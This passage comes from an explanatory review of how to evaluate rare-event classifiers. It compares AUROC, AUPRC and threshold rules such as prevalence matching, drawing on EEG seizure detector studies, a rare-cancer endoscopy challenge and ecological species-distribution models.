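The paper has a second version, which covers prevalence matching and includes prevalence in the operating condition. But the expected loss is then an average over all prevalences from 0 to 100%, and a ward at 1% is near one end of that range. When the operating condition is known in advance, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for that condition and measuring the loss there instead of using the average.

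### Seventeen newborns

Temko, Thomas and colleagues (2011) give results for individual patients in *Performance assessment for EEG-based neonatal seizure detectors*. They tested a detector on 268 hours of EEG, containing 705 seizures, from 17 full-term babies in Cork. All the babies had seizures after a brain injury from lack of oxygen. For each baby, they tested the detector after training it on only the other 16.

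The ROC area was above 91% for every baby and averaged 96.3%. The detector still made one false detection an hour, or 24 a day, when set to catch about 89% of seizures. These false detections lasted 2.7 minutes on average. At half that rate, it caught about 82% of seizures, but the results for individual babies varied widely. The table shows the five babies whose results Temko and colleagues single out as poor, and two others for comparison. Time in seizure is calculated from the number of seizures and their mean length.

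| Baby | Time in seizure | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Seizures caught at 0.5 false detections an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4% | 98.0% | 31.7% | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 94.6% | 62.2% | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 91.5% | 41.2% | 10 of 17 |
| 5 | 20% | 91.5% | 71.3% | 31 of 49 |
| 10 | 23% | 93.8% | 87.9% | 15 of 25 |
| 6 | 14% | 94.6% | 74.2% | 41 of 41 |
| 9 | 57% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 156 of 156 |

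Babies 2 and 6 had the same ROC area, but the detector missed one of baby 2's three seizures and none of baby 6's 41. Baby 7 had a higher ROC area than baby 9, but the detector missed half of baby 7's seizures. These proportions are imprecise for babies with few seizures, but baby 10 had 25, and doubling the permitted false detections didn't help the detector catch any more of them.

Temko and colleagues conclude that the precision-recall area represents performance better than the ROC area does when seizures are very rare, as they were in babies 1, 2 and 7. The table supports this only in part. Precision falls when seizures are rare, so these babies would have had lower precision-recall areas even if the detector had ranked their windows as well as the other babies'. Among the babies with more seizure time, the precision-recall area is a poor guide to performance. Baby 10's area was well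 above baby 6's, yet the detector caught 60% of baby 10's seizures and all of baby 6's.

Another result suggests that real seizure scores can look like detector B's. At a threshold strict enough to give no false detections, the system caught some part of more than half of the seizures but flagged less than 20% of the seizure time. Some stretches of seizure therefore scored above all the non-seizure time, though many did not.

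### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers respond to these problems by replacing AUROC with AUPRC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the best-known case for this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They start from the fact that precision depends on prevalence. A classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% has a precision of 60% when positives and negatives are equally common, but 33% when there are three negatives for each positive. Its point on the ROC plot is the same in both cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier object that readers see a high specificity and wrongly infer that most positive predictions are correct, but they don't say that the ROC plot itself is wrong.

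Detectors A and B illustrate another argument for AUPRC. At 1% prevalence, A has an AUPRC of about 0.40 and B about 0.73, a difference that AUROC doesn't show. Recent papers still recommend AUPRC for this kind of reason. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes AUROC as potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, because even many false positives give a low FPR when divided by a huge number of negatives. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same point. It also calculates F1 at a prevalence-matched threshold. On a dataset of card payments of which 0.17% are fraudulent, it flags the 0.17% with the highest scores.

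Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that this is a misunderstanding of what the two curves are for. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. Each classifier's AUROC was the same at every ratio, but its AUPRC changed drastically. For one classifier, precision at the same point on the ROC curve was 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They argue that a reader of the ROC curve can still find the lower figure by calculating it from the TPR, the FPR and the prevalence.

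At 10% prevalence, detector A's AUPRC would be about 0.77, higher than B's at 1%, although B is the better detector for any ward that needs to keep false alarms down. Comparing AUPRCs from two hospitals can therefore favor the worse detector. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the score of a random classifier, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these removed the effect of prevalence.

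McDermott and colleagues trace the popularity of AUPRC to a brief remark in a 2006 paper by Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much more common than the other. Temko and colleagues repeat the remark. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

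McDermott and colleagues also show that AUPRC averages the same FPRs as AUROC but first divides each by the share of windows flagged at that threshold, so false positives near the top of the ranking count for more. Suppose that on the day with 14 seizure windows, the highest score belongs to a non-seizure window and the second highest to a seizure window. Swapping them raises AUROC by 1/19,964. If the lowest-scoring seizure window ranks 200th, swapping it with the non-seizure window just above it raises AUROC by the same amount. If AUPRC is calculated as average precision, the first swap raises it by 0.036 and the second by 0.000025, about 1,400 times less.

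The threshold determines which mistakes should count for more. For a unit that flags 200 windows a day, the first swap makes no difference, because staff would check both windows anyway. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main concern, since thresholds will then be low, and AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not an issue. Their example for AUPRC is choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

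Seizure monitoring fits neither description well. Misses are the worse error, which is a reason to use AUROC, but a ward that can't answer hundreds of alarms a day can't use a low threshold, so the top of the ranking matters most. If the ward did need to catch 95% of seizure windows, detector A would be the better choice, with 353 false positives a day against 497, even though the other detector has a much higher AUPRC.

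Tuning a model to AUPRC pooled across patients can also favor those with higher prevalence. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly picked the model changes that most improved overall AUPRC. This mainly benefited the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the AUROC of the 1% group fell. On real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew with the difference in prevalence. In the Cork recordings, baby 9 spent nearly 14 hours in seizure and baby 7 about six minutes. Developers who tuned a detector to the pooled AUPRC of such patients would mostly be tuning it to babies like baby 9.

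### Guidance for medical models

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, a group of medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers, review 32 measures and write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". AUROC measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without, and in their view it was never meant to measure the cost of errors. They advise against AUPRC because it mixes separation with the cost of errors. AUPRC ignores true negatives, which implies an unstated judgment about costs. The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

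The partial AUROC covers only part of the ROC curve. Richardson and colleagues recommend it for people who care most about the highest-scoring cases, and show that the area up to an FPR of 10% differs between two classifiers with the same full AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues object that a limit on the FPR has no basis in decision theory, because the acceptable FPR depends on the prevalence and on how many cases the model catches.

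For seizure alarms, the limit can at least be based on how many alarms the staff can answer. But a limit of 10% is much too high, because it allows 143 false-positive windows a day. The area up to that point would still include many thresholds that no ward could use.

Van Calster and colleagues say in their guidance that no particular AUROC makes a model useful, because AUROC doesn't reflect how harmful each kind of error is. AUROC also doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate. Dividing them all by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though a patient almost certain to have cancer would then appear to be at very low risk. The guidance's worked example is a test for ovarian cancer that gives each woman one prediction, in a group where 49% of tumours were malignant, so it doesn't show how the recommended measures behave with rare events or with a monitor that makes a new prediction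 every minute.

### A test with rare cancers

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the RARE25 challenge, a competition to find early cancerous changes in endoscope images of Barrett's oesophagus, an altered lining of the lower gullet in which cancer occasionally develops. Eleven teams trained models on 3,095 public images, 158 of which showed early cancerous changes. The organisers then tested the models on 26,408 hidden images, 3,232 of them positive. They also drew 1,000 smaller samples with 100 negatives for each positive, a ratio they considered realistic for routine check-ups.

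The winning team had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set, but its precision was 32% at a threshold that caught 90% of the positive images. In the samples with 100 negatives per positive, the median precision at 90% recall was 3.5%, or about 28 false positives for each true one, and no team reached 4%.

Prevalence explains nearly all of this drop. A precision of 32% on the full test set implies an FPR of about 27%, and the same FPR with 100 negatives per positive gives a precision of 3.3%. The model ranked the images about as well as before.

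In the competition, the ranking of models by AUPRC also differed between the full test set and the realistic samples. The winning team had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, at 0.822, but another team had the highest in the realistic samples, with a median of 0.532. Jaspers and colleagues conclude that both AUROC and AUPRC can hide clinically important differences. They consider it essential to report precision at the recall that doctors require, along with its uncertainty.

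### What to report beside AUROC

Van Calster and colleagues recommend three additions to AUROC for any medical model: a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risks; net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds; and a plot of the scores for patients with and without the condition. The score plot would make the difference between detectors A and B easy to see, because B's seizure scores would be more spread out.

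A seizure detector also needs results at the threshold that the ward or family will use, including the TPR and the number of false alarms per 24 hours. The TPR and FPR together allow any hospital to work out the precision for its own patients:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

When prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%, detector A's precision at a TPR of 70% falls from 16% to 2%, and detector B's falls from 62% to 14%. Readers cannot calculate any of these figures from a paper that gives only the AUROC of 0.95.

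Results for individual patients matter too, because an average depends on which patients are in the test set. Temko and colleagues point out that they could have reported a ROC area of 98.8% instead of 96.3% if they had tested their detector only on babies 4, 11, 14 and 17.

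## The Stanford seizure study that used a prevalence-matched threshold

In February 2024, in *npj Digital Medicine*, Saab and colleagues compared two seizure detectors trained on the same recordings. One learned to recognise only the start of a seizure, while the other also learned 25 other things that hospital staff note on an EEG, such as slowing or movement. The second detector had a higher AUROC, a lower FPR at what the paper describes as a prevalence-matched threshold, and fewer false positives per 24 hours at a fixed recall. But the first detector's FPR is too high for a threshold that matches prevalence.

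### Training labels from routine notes

In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) took the short notes that Stanford's technicians and trainees type on a recording and used them as training labels instead of expert annotations. They estimated that labeling the same 136,014 recordings by hand would take clinicians more than 25,000 hours and cost over $3 million.

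Individual notes make poor labels. The hospitals tell technicians to mark anything doubtful, and technicians often mark only some of the seizures in a recording. A specialist checked 112 recordings and found that only 37% of the marked seizures were real (precision) and that technicians had marked only 45% of the real seizures (recall).

A neural network trained on these notes still reached an AUROC of 0.93 for children and 0.94 for adults on one-minute windows. The 2020 study compared it with Persyst 13, a commercial detector in clinical use. For children, the network had an F1 of 0.77 and Persyst had 0.61, both with an FPR of 10%. For adults, the network had a higher F1 than Persyst (0.76 vs. 0.65) but also a higher FPR (7.9% vs. 5.4%).

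About 20% of the test windows in that study contained seizures, far more than in an ordinary recording, which raises precision and F1. The study picked possible operating points from the ROC curve rather than matching thresholds to prevalence. One of these points, for children, had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 25%. Saab and colleagues described this as a quarter of the predicted seizure windows being false positives, but that confuses the FPR with the share of flagged windows that are wrong. That share would be 53% at 20% prevalence, and 89% at the 3.3% prevalence of the later study's test collection.

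For the 2024 study, Saab and colleagues used 68,920 hours of EEG recorded between 2006 and 2017 from 12,297 patients at Stanford's adult and children's hospitals. They split the recordings into about 4.1 million one-minute windows and searched the notes for 26 kinds of event, which they call attributes. For example, "sz", "spasm" and "absence" all count as seizures, and a bare "x" counts as an unknown abnormality. A note gives only an event's start time, so only the window containing it gets the label.

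For testing, two specialists annotated randomly selected recordings from patients who were not in the training data. This gave 37,588 windows (626 hours). Seizures appeared in 1,244 of the windows, a prevalence of 3.3%, compared with 0.6% in the training data.

Training on the large set of unreliable labels worked better than training on a small set of good ones. A model trained on 16,058 of the expert-labelled windows, including 408 seizures, had an AUROC of 73.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The same kind of model trained on the 4.1 million windows labelled from notes had an AUROC of 85.6.

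### A model trained on 26 attributes

The model with an AUROC of 85.6 is the binary model, which learned only to separate windows with a seizure onset from all others. In training, a window full of abnormal spikes had the same label as one from a healthy sleeping patient, since neither contained a seizure. Saab and colleagues suspected that this caused the model's mistakes on abnormal EEGs. People who train to read EEGs learn to name the abnormalities and artefacts that resemble seizures, so the researchers trained a second, multilabel model to do the same. Saab's 2023 thesis, *Towards cost-effective and trustworthy healthcare machine learning*, applies the same idea to chest X-rays, where a model first learns to outline a collapsed lung instead of only reporting whether there is one.

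Both models are small networks of a type called S4, which can process long sequences. Each window has 12,000 readings from each of 19 electrodes. The multilabel model gives a probability for each of the 26 attributes, but the tests use only its probability of seizure. For both models, the researchers kept the version with the best AUROC on a validation set, so they did not select either one for having few false positives.

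The preprint, in which Saab and colleagues first described the work in 2023, gives these AUROCs:

| Group | Binary model | Multilabel model |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 85.6 | 91.5 |
| Adults | 89.4 | 92.7 |
| Adults in intensive care | 88.5 | 94.0 |
| Children | 82.9 | 91.2 |
| Focal spike-and-wave seizures | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Seizures with evolving rhythmic slowing | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Generalised spike-and-wave seizures | 85.5 | 90.0 |

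The gap between adults and children shrank from 6.5 points to 1.5. The gains in the last two rows could be due to chance, because the specialists identified only 81 and 53 seizures of those types.

The researchers also tried shorter lists of attributes. With only spikes and slowing added to seizures, the overall AUROC was 88.4, but for generalised seizures it fell to 73.7, with a wide margin of error. With all the abnormal attributes but no ordinary ones, such as sleep or open eyes, the overall AUROC was 91.4, almost the same as with the full list. This fits their explanation that the binary model's weakness was distinguishing seizures from other abnormalities.

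### False positives at the matched threshold

Saab and colleagues calculated the FPRs at a threshold where "the class balance of the model predictions matches the ground truth class balance". They give no reason for the choice. In the preprint, they repeat the rule in the caption of a chart comparing the two models' FPRs, so the rule seems to apply to both.

The binary model had an overall FPR of 0.08 and the multilabel model 0.02. Saab and colleagues don't convert these rates to windows per day, but at 3.3% prevalence, a day has about 1,392 non-seizure windows. The binary model would therefore produce about 111 false-positive windows a day and the multilabel model about 28.

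The binary model's FPR was highest, at 0.27, on windows that technicians had wrongly marked as seizures. Saab and colleagues were not surprised, because the model had learned some of the technicians' mistakes from their notes. The next highest rates were for unknown abnormalities and slowing. The multilabel model had lower rates for all three, with the FPR for unknown abnormalities falling from 0.15 to 0.08.

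Even a rate of 0.08 can produce many false positives for a very ill patient, whose EEG may be abnormal all day. If every window showed an unknown abnormality and the model flagged them at that average rate, it would produce about 115 false positives a day. A ward with many such patients would get far more false positives per patient than the overall figure of 28.

### Checking the rates against the rule

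The binary model's FPR of 0.08 is well above 3.4%, the highest a matched threshold could produce on the full test collection. If the FPR refers to that collection, which has 36,344 non-seizure windows, the model produced about 2,900 false positives. A matched threshold would flag only 1,244 windows in all, less than half as many. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even an FPR of 0.075 would mean more than 2,700 false positives.

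The multilabel model's false positive rate of 0.02 does fit. It means about 727 of the 1,244 flagged windows were false positives and about 517 were true positives, for a TPR of about 42%. Because 0.02 is rounded, the TPR could be anywhere from 27% to 56%.

As a rough guide, the worked example's normal-distribution model with equal spreads predicts a matched FPR of 1.9% and a TPR of 45% for an AUROC of 91.5 at this prevalence, close to the figures above. For the binary model's AUROC of 85.6, it predicts an FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 31%. Both FPRs round to 0.02. At matched thresholds on the same windows, one model can have a quarter of the other's false positives only if it also has a quarter of the other's misses.

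One possible explanation is that the FPRs come from a different set of windows. Saab and colleagues divided the expert-labelled patients into training, validation and test groups, and the main AUROCs come from the test group. Together, the validation and test groups have 21,530 windows, 836 of them with seizures. On those windows, a matched threshold would give an FPR of at most 0.040, half the reported 0.08, even if the model missed every seizure. An FPR of 0.08 with a matched threshold would require a prevalence of at least 7%.

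The researchers might have used a set with extra seizure windows, as they did in 2020. At 20% prevalence, a matched FPR of 0.08 would mean a TPR of 68%, which is plausible. But the multilabel model's FPR of 0.02 would mean a TPR of 92%, and a model that good would normally have an AUROC of at least 95. So a set like this could explain one of the two FPRs but probably not both.

Another possibility is that they matched the threshold on one group of patients and calculated the FPR on another. The share of windows flagged could then be well above the prevalence in the second group. Similarly, in *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026), a study of warnings before seizures, a threshold chosen on one group of patients to give at most one false alarm an hour produced 1.24 an hour on new patients. That is 24% over the target, whereas the Stanford binary model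 would have to be more than 100% over its target. The multilabel model's threshold would also have to have carried over to the second group much better than the binary model's, which is possible because two models' scores can shift by different amounts between groups of patients.

Either the threshold values or the number of windows each model flagged would show which explanation is right, but the preprint's supplement contains neither. Saab and colleagues made their code public, but the recordings are confidential patient data, so outsiders can't rerun the calculation.

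If the binary model flagged more windows than the multilabel model, part of the drop in FPR came from a stricter threshold rather than better detection. Under the normal-distribution model, a detector with the binary model's AUROC and an FPR of 0.08 has a TPR of 54%. One with the multilabel model's AUROC and an FPR of 0.02 has a TPR of about 45%, so it would produce fewer false positives but miss more seizures. Judging which model is better therefore requires their TPRs as well as their FPRs.

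### False positives per 24 hours

This problem doesn't affect the study's measure of clinical usefulness, false positives per 24 hours, because Saab and colleagues compared the two models at the same recall (50%, 80% or 90%).

The researchers explain that the recall a hospital needs depends on how it uses the model. Counting a patient's seizures requires high recall, but a lower recall is acceptable for deciding which parts of a recording to read first, because a specialist will still read the rest. Prevalence matching doesn't let the hospital choose its recall, and it probably gave the multilabel model a recall of about 42%, lower than any of the three levels the researchers considered worth testing.

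The tolerance for late detections, one minute or five, also depends on the use. The one-minute tolerance is for uses such as finding where in the brain a seizure starts, which requires looking at the EEG before the seizure spreads. A delay matters less for counting seizures.

The multilabel model produced roughly half as many false positives as the binary model at all six combinations of recall and tolerance. This agrees with the AUROCs. In the normal-distribution model, ignoring the tolerances, the binary model would produce 2.5 times as many false positives as the multilabel model at 50% recall, 1.9 times as many at 80% and 1.6 times as many at 90%. The halving is therefore better evidence of an improvement than the fall in FPR from 0.08 to 0.02.

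The counts don't exactly match the number of times a nurse would respond to an alarm and find no seizure. A detection three minutes into a seizure is a false positive under the one-minute tolerance, although a nurse who responded might find the patient still in seizure. Saab and colleagues also don't describe merging neighbouring flagged windows into one alarm, so a single long artefact might count several times. A threshold that gives a recall of 80% on annotated recordings may also give a different recall on new patients, for the same reason that the forecasting study missed its false-alarm target.

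The focus on onsets could also affect the matched threshold. In 2020, Saab and colleagues found that their model tended to give high scores throughout a seizure, not just at its start. If only the first minute of a five-minute seizure counts as positive, a model that flags all five minutes gets one true positive and four false positives. It also uses five of the windows it can flag under the rule, which leaves fewer for other seizures.

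### Stated limits and later use of the rule

Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the notes contain many false seizure labels and that their text search may misread some notes or fail at hospitals where staff write differently. They would also have liked to test more patient groups and seizure types. They did not examine calibration, which they say should be checked before anyone relies on such a model.

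They didn't test the models on other EEG equipment or at other hospitals either. The 2020 study suggests that a change of hospital could matter a great deal. Saab and colleagues trained one model on Stanford recordings and another on a public dataset from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. The Temple model's AUROC was 24 points lower than the Stanford model's on Stanford patients, while the Stanford model was 4 points behind on Temple patients. A matched threshold would be at least as hard to transfer, because it depends on the scores keeping the same values at a new hospital as well as on their ranking.

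No later seizure study seems to have adopted prevalence matching, but the rule appears in other work on rare events. *Detecting Scarce and Sparse Anomalous* (2025) addresses problems in which groups of items have labels but the individual items don't. It applies the rule to the unlabelled items instead of using the default threshold of 0.5. This requires an estimate of prevalence but no item labels, so a hospital could in principle do the same with unannotated EEGs.

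The paper justifies using the threshold on new data by assuming that an item with given features has the same probability of being positive in both datasets. That assumption fails if seizures become rarer while seizure and non-seizure windows look the same as before. The old threshold then flags a larger share of the recording than seizures occupy.

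## Experiments that compare threshold rules or change the prevalence

Ecologists have tested prevalence matching more directly than medical researchers have. Their models estimate the probability that a species lives at each site on a map, and they choose a threshold above which the map shows the species as present. Most species are rare, as seizures are, so the problem is much the same. In these tests, matching works better than a default threshold of 0.5, especially when the total number of occupied sites must be accurate. The results are less informative about seizure alarms, because ecologists usually give misses and false positives similar weight and know roughly how common each species is.

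### Thirteen tree species in Utah

In *A comparison of the performance of threshold criteria for binary classification*, Freeman and Moisen (2008) tested 11 threshold rules on models of 13 tree species in the mountains of northern Utah. Prevalence matching gave the best estimates of each species' prevalence, closely followed by the threshold that maximises kappa, a measure of agreement between predictions and truth beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). These two rules also had the highest mean kappa on independent test data. The choice of rule mattered most for species that were rare or hard to model. For those species, a threshold of 0.5 underestimated prevalence and sometimes gave a much lower kappa.

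In a paper about their software, *PresenceAbsence* (2008), Freeman and Moisen give results for three types of model at 386 test sites. Lodgepole pine was present at 11% of the sites and Rocky Mountain juniper at 12%. The pine models had AUROCs of 0.97 or 0.98, and with a cut-off of 0.5 they flagged 10% to 13% of sites. The juniper models had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80 and flagged only 1% to 5% with the same cut-off. A weak model seldom gives a rare event a probability above one half, so it flags very few sites at the default cut-off.

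The next table shows one model of white fir, which grew at 11% of the sites.

| Threshold | Sites flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 84% | 80% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 66% | 92% | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 57% | 96% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 34% | 99% | 0.44 |

The matched threshold is slightly below 0.3, where kappa is also near its highest value. It identifies well over half of the fir sites, compared with a third at 0.5. But a forester who wanted to protect nearly all of the fir would choose 0.1, which has the lowest kappa in the table.

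Freeman and Moisen say that using the prevalence as the cut-off gets the total right nearly as well as matching predicted prevalence to observed prevalence. Their table contradicts this for white fir, which has a prevalence of 0.11. At a cut-off of 0.1, the three models flagged between 27% and 33% of sites, at least two and a half times the actual share.

Freeman and Moisen's software can also find the highest threshold that gives a required sensitivity. They suggest that such a rule may suit particular uses better than prevalence matching. But it can fail badly with a poor model. For one of the juniper models, requiring 85% sensitivity lowered the threshold to zero, which flags every site.

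The result about totals carries over to seizures, because a matched threshold produces equal numbers of misses and false positives on any data, and these cancel in the total. The result about kappa carries over less well, because kappa doesn't account for one kind of error being worse than the other. Seizures are also rarer, often taking up 1% of a recording or less, whereas the Utah species grew at 6% to 30% of sites. Finally, a map-maker can wait until every site has a score before choosing the threshold, which a detector running in real time can't do.

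### Plants, reef fish and birds

Gigot-Léandri, Morand and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *How to Optimize Multispecies Set Predictions in Presence–Absence Modeling?*, using models of 5,016 European plants, 1,796 reef fish and 27 North American birds. One of their rules, the species frequency threshold, applies prevalence matching to each species separately. They set it once from the model's training data and once from a separate validation set.

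Their main scores compare the predicted and true lists of species at each site, then average over sites. The table gives the F1 scores. The tuned threshold is a single value for all species, chosen to maximise the score. MaxExp, the researchers' own method, picks the list with the highest expected score.

| Rule | Plants | Reef fish | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.292 | 0.645 |
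| Matched on training data | 0.305 | 0.293 | 0.660 |
| Matched on validation data | 0.311 | 0.366 | 0.652 |
| Tuned on validation data | 0.334 | 0.376 | 0.704 |
| MaxExp | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.713 |

Gigot-Léandri and colleagues used four scores, which gives 24 comparisons between matching and the 0.5 cut-off. Matching did better in 23 of them. It did worse than the tuned threshold in 23 of 24, partly because the researchers tuned that threshold for whichever score they were measuring, whereas they set the matching threshold to match the totals.

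Scores calculated for each species across all sites are closer to seizure detection, which involves finding one kind of event among many windows. Prevalence matching beat the 0.5 cut-off in all of these comparisons. With validation data, it had a slightly higher F1 than thresholds tuned for each species for birds (0.654 against 0.652), but its F1 was lower for plants (0.075 against 0.092) and fish (0.074 against 0.089).

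In the reef fish study, matching scored 0.293 with a threshold from the training data and 0.366 with one from the validation data. Gigot-Léandri and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the training surveys differed from the test surveys. Another possible cause is that models tend to give more confident scores to data they have already seen, which would make a threshold matched on those scores wrong for new data. Either way, a hospital should match its threshold on recordings that the detector never trained on.

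The researchers also tried a version of matching that needs no labels. It adds up the predicted probabilities at a site and flags that many species, starting with the most probable. It had a higher F1 than the frequency threshold for plants and birds, and almost the same F1 for fish. A seizure detector could do the equivalent by adding up the window probabilities over many recordings, flagging that number of windows and keeping the resulting cut-off. This works only if the probabilities are accurate.

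### Youden's index and other rules in medicine

Medical researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or equivalently TPR minus FPR. Lowering the threshold raises the index as long as the newly flagged scores are more common among positives than among negatives. If the probabilities are calibrated, the index stops rising when the threshold equals the prevalence.

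*Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) reports that the Youden threshold was close to the observed death rate for most groups of patients, and that it gave better balanced accuracy than a cut-off of 0.5 or one equal to the death rate. The better balanced accuracy was inevitable, at least on the data used to choose the threshold, because balanced accuracy is a linear function of Youden's index.

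When seizures are rare, a Youden threshold produces far more false positives than a prevalence-matched threshold, as the worked example showed for a cut-off equal to the prevalence. The rules differ much less when the classes are nearly balanced. In *A Ten-Gene Transcriptomic Biomarker Panel for Glioma Classification and Prognosis* (2026), a study of 111 brain tumours of one type and 76 of another, the thresholds that maximised Youden's index, F1 and balanced accuracy were all between 0.45 and 0.52.

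A Youden threshold can also change a lot from one set of patients to the next. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* (2026) describes a model that looks for a warning sign in videos of infants. The best threshold on the test set was 0.61, which caught 10 of 19 affected infants and wrongly flagged 16 of 167 others. The best threshold on the validation set was 0.26, which caught 11 of the 19 affected infants in the test set and wrongly flagged 41 others. With so few affected infants, much of the difference between the thresholds could be due to chance, but a hospital choosing a threshold from a small set of seizures would have the same problem.

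The threshold that maximizes F1 is also unstable. In simulations of financial risk, Nikolopoulos found that it moved by more than 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 1 as prevalence changed, and that it varied between random samples with the same prevalence.

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, chose Youden thresholds on a validation set of children's chest X-rays and applied them to a test set in which 62.5% of the images showed pneumonia. The sensitivities and specificities of the eight pretrained models imply that they flagged between 74% and 79% of the test images. ResNet-50 made about 76 false positives and 6 misses, whereas a matched threshold would have made the two numbers equal. Vangala and colleagues also define a matched threshold that uses only unlabelled test scores and an assumed prevalence, but they treat it as a sensitivity analysis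 because the prevalence has to come from an outside source.

### Cut-offs for seizure detectors

No EEG study seems to have compared matching directly with the other rules, but two made relevant comparisons of cut-offs. *Improved patient specific seizure detection during pre-surgical evaluation* (Chua, Patel and colleagues, 2011) used a detector that calculated probabilities with a seizure prevalence of about 0.4%. A cut-off of 0.5 missed many seizures. The researchers chose 0.05 by combining sensitivity and false detections per hour into a single measure of distance from perfect performance. This measure gives one extra false detection per hour the same weight as the loss of all sensitivity, a choice they don't discuss.

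The other study, *Expert and deep learning model identification of iEEG seizures* (Desai, Afzal and colleagues, 2023), used recordings from an implanted device that stimulates the brain when it detects abnormal activity. The device stores 90-second recordings from up to four channels. Its maker, NeuroPace, employs several of the authors. Three epilepsy specialists independently labelled the channels in 1,000 recordings from 100 patients, and the researchers compared these labels with a neural network's at cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8.

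On channels where all three specialists agreed that there was no seizure, the network was wrong 10.2% of the time at a cut-off of 0.5 and 4.6% at 0.8. Desai and colleagues don't report the share of all channels that the network flagged, but their agreement figures imply about 47% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.8.

| Specialist | Channels marked as seizure | Agreement at 0.5 | Agreement at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
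| 1 | 41.7% | 86.8% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 87.0% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 85.0% | 84.3% |

The network agreed more with each specialist at the cut-off where its flagged share was closer to the specialist's own. This is consistent with matching being a good way to maximise agreement when the classes are fairly balanced. The best cut-off therefore depended on whose labels the researchers took as the truth.

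The device stored those recordings because it had detected a long stretch of abnormal activity, and the researchers chose them because 30% to 40% of such recordings contain seizures. Fewer than 5% of the recordings that the device makes at fixed times contain seizures, so the chosen recordings do not represent a day of monitoring.

### Moving a threshold to another ward

Suppose a hospital sets a prevalence-matched threshold for detector A, from the worked example, on a ward where 3% of windows contain seizure, then uses the same detector and threshold on a ward where 0.5% do. The score distributions within each class stay the same. The table gives average numbers of one-minute windows per patient per day.

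| Situation | Seizure windows | Flagged | True positives | False positives | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% ward, matched there | 43 | 43 | 24 | 19 | 55% |
| 0.5% ward, same threshold | 7.2 | 24 | 4.0 | 20 | 55% |
| 0.5% ward, matched again | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 35% |
| No seizures, same threshold | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | none |
| No seizures, top 3% flagged | 0 | 43 | 0 | 43 | none |

After the move, the detector flags more than three times as many windows as actually contain a seizure. The number of false positives hardly changes, but precision falls from 55% to 17%. For a nurse checking the flagged windows, five out of six would now be false alarms, up from about half.

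Matching the threshold again would remove about 15 false positives and 1.5 true positives a day. A hospital that considered a missed seizure window as bad as 20 false positives would do better to keep the old threshold. A threshold matched on the 0.5% ward would catch only 35% of seizure windows on the 3% ward and miss 28 a day.

A threshold chosen for a fixed sensitivity can stay the same when only the prevalence changes, because the sensitivity stays the same. The number of false positives per true positive still changes. Kljajic and colleagues simulated a detector of newborn seizures with sensitivity and specificity both fixed at 90%. It made fewer than one false positive per true positive when seizure and non-seizure time were equal, but more than five when there was 50 times as much non-seizure time as seizure time. Its estimates of seizure burden also got worse.

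Prevalence can shift even within one public dataset. *Calibration Methods for Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms*, by Borovac, Agustsson and colleagues, uses Temple University recordings in which seizures take up 4.4% of the training set, 2.9% of the validation set and 6.3% of the test set. A developer who matched a threshold on the validation set would then test it on data with more than twice the prevalence.

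In the last row of the table, the program flags a fixed share of each patient's recording. If a patient has no seizures, every flagged window is a false positive. This was true of 139 of the 214 newborns in the study by Rennie and colleagues. Matching the share to each patient's own prevalence would correctly flag nothing in these newborns, but it would require already knowing that they had no seizures, which would make the detector unnecessary.

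Studies can easily overlook patients without seizures. Kljajic and colleagues point out that the share of seizures detected is undefined for them. Borovac and colleagues averaged sensitivity and specificity only over patients with at least one seizure segment. Of the 79 newborns in their data, this left out the 41 for whom any alarm would be false.

### Prevalence depends on the labels

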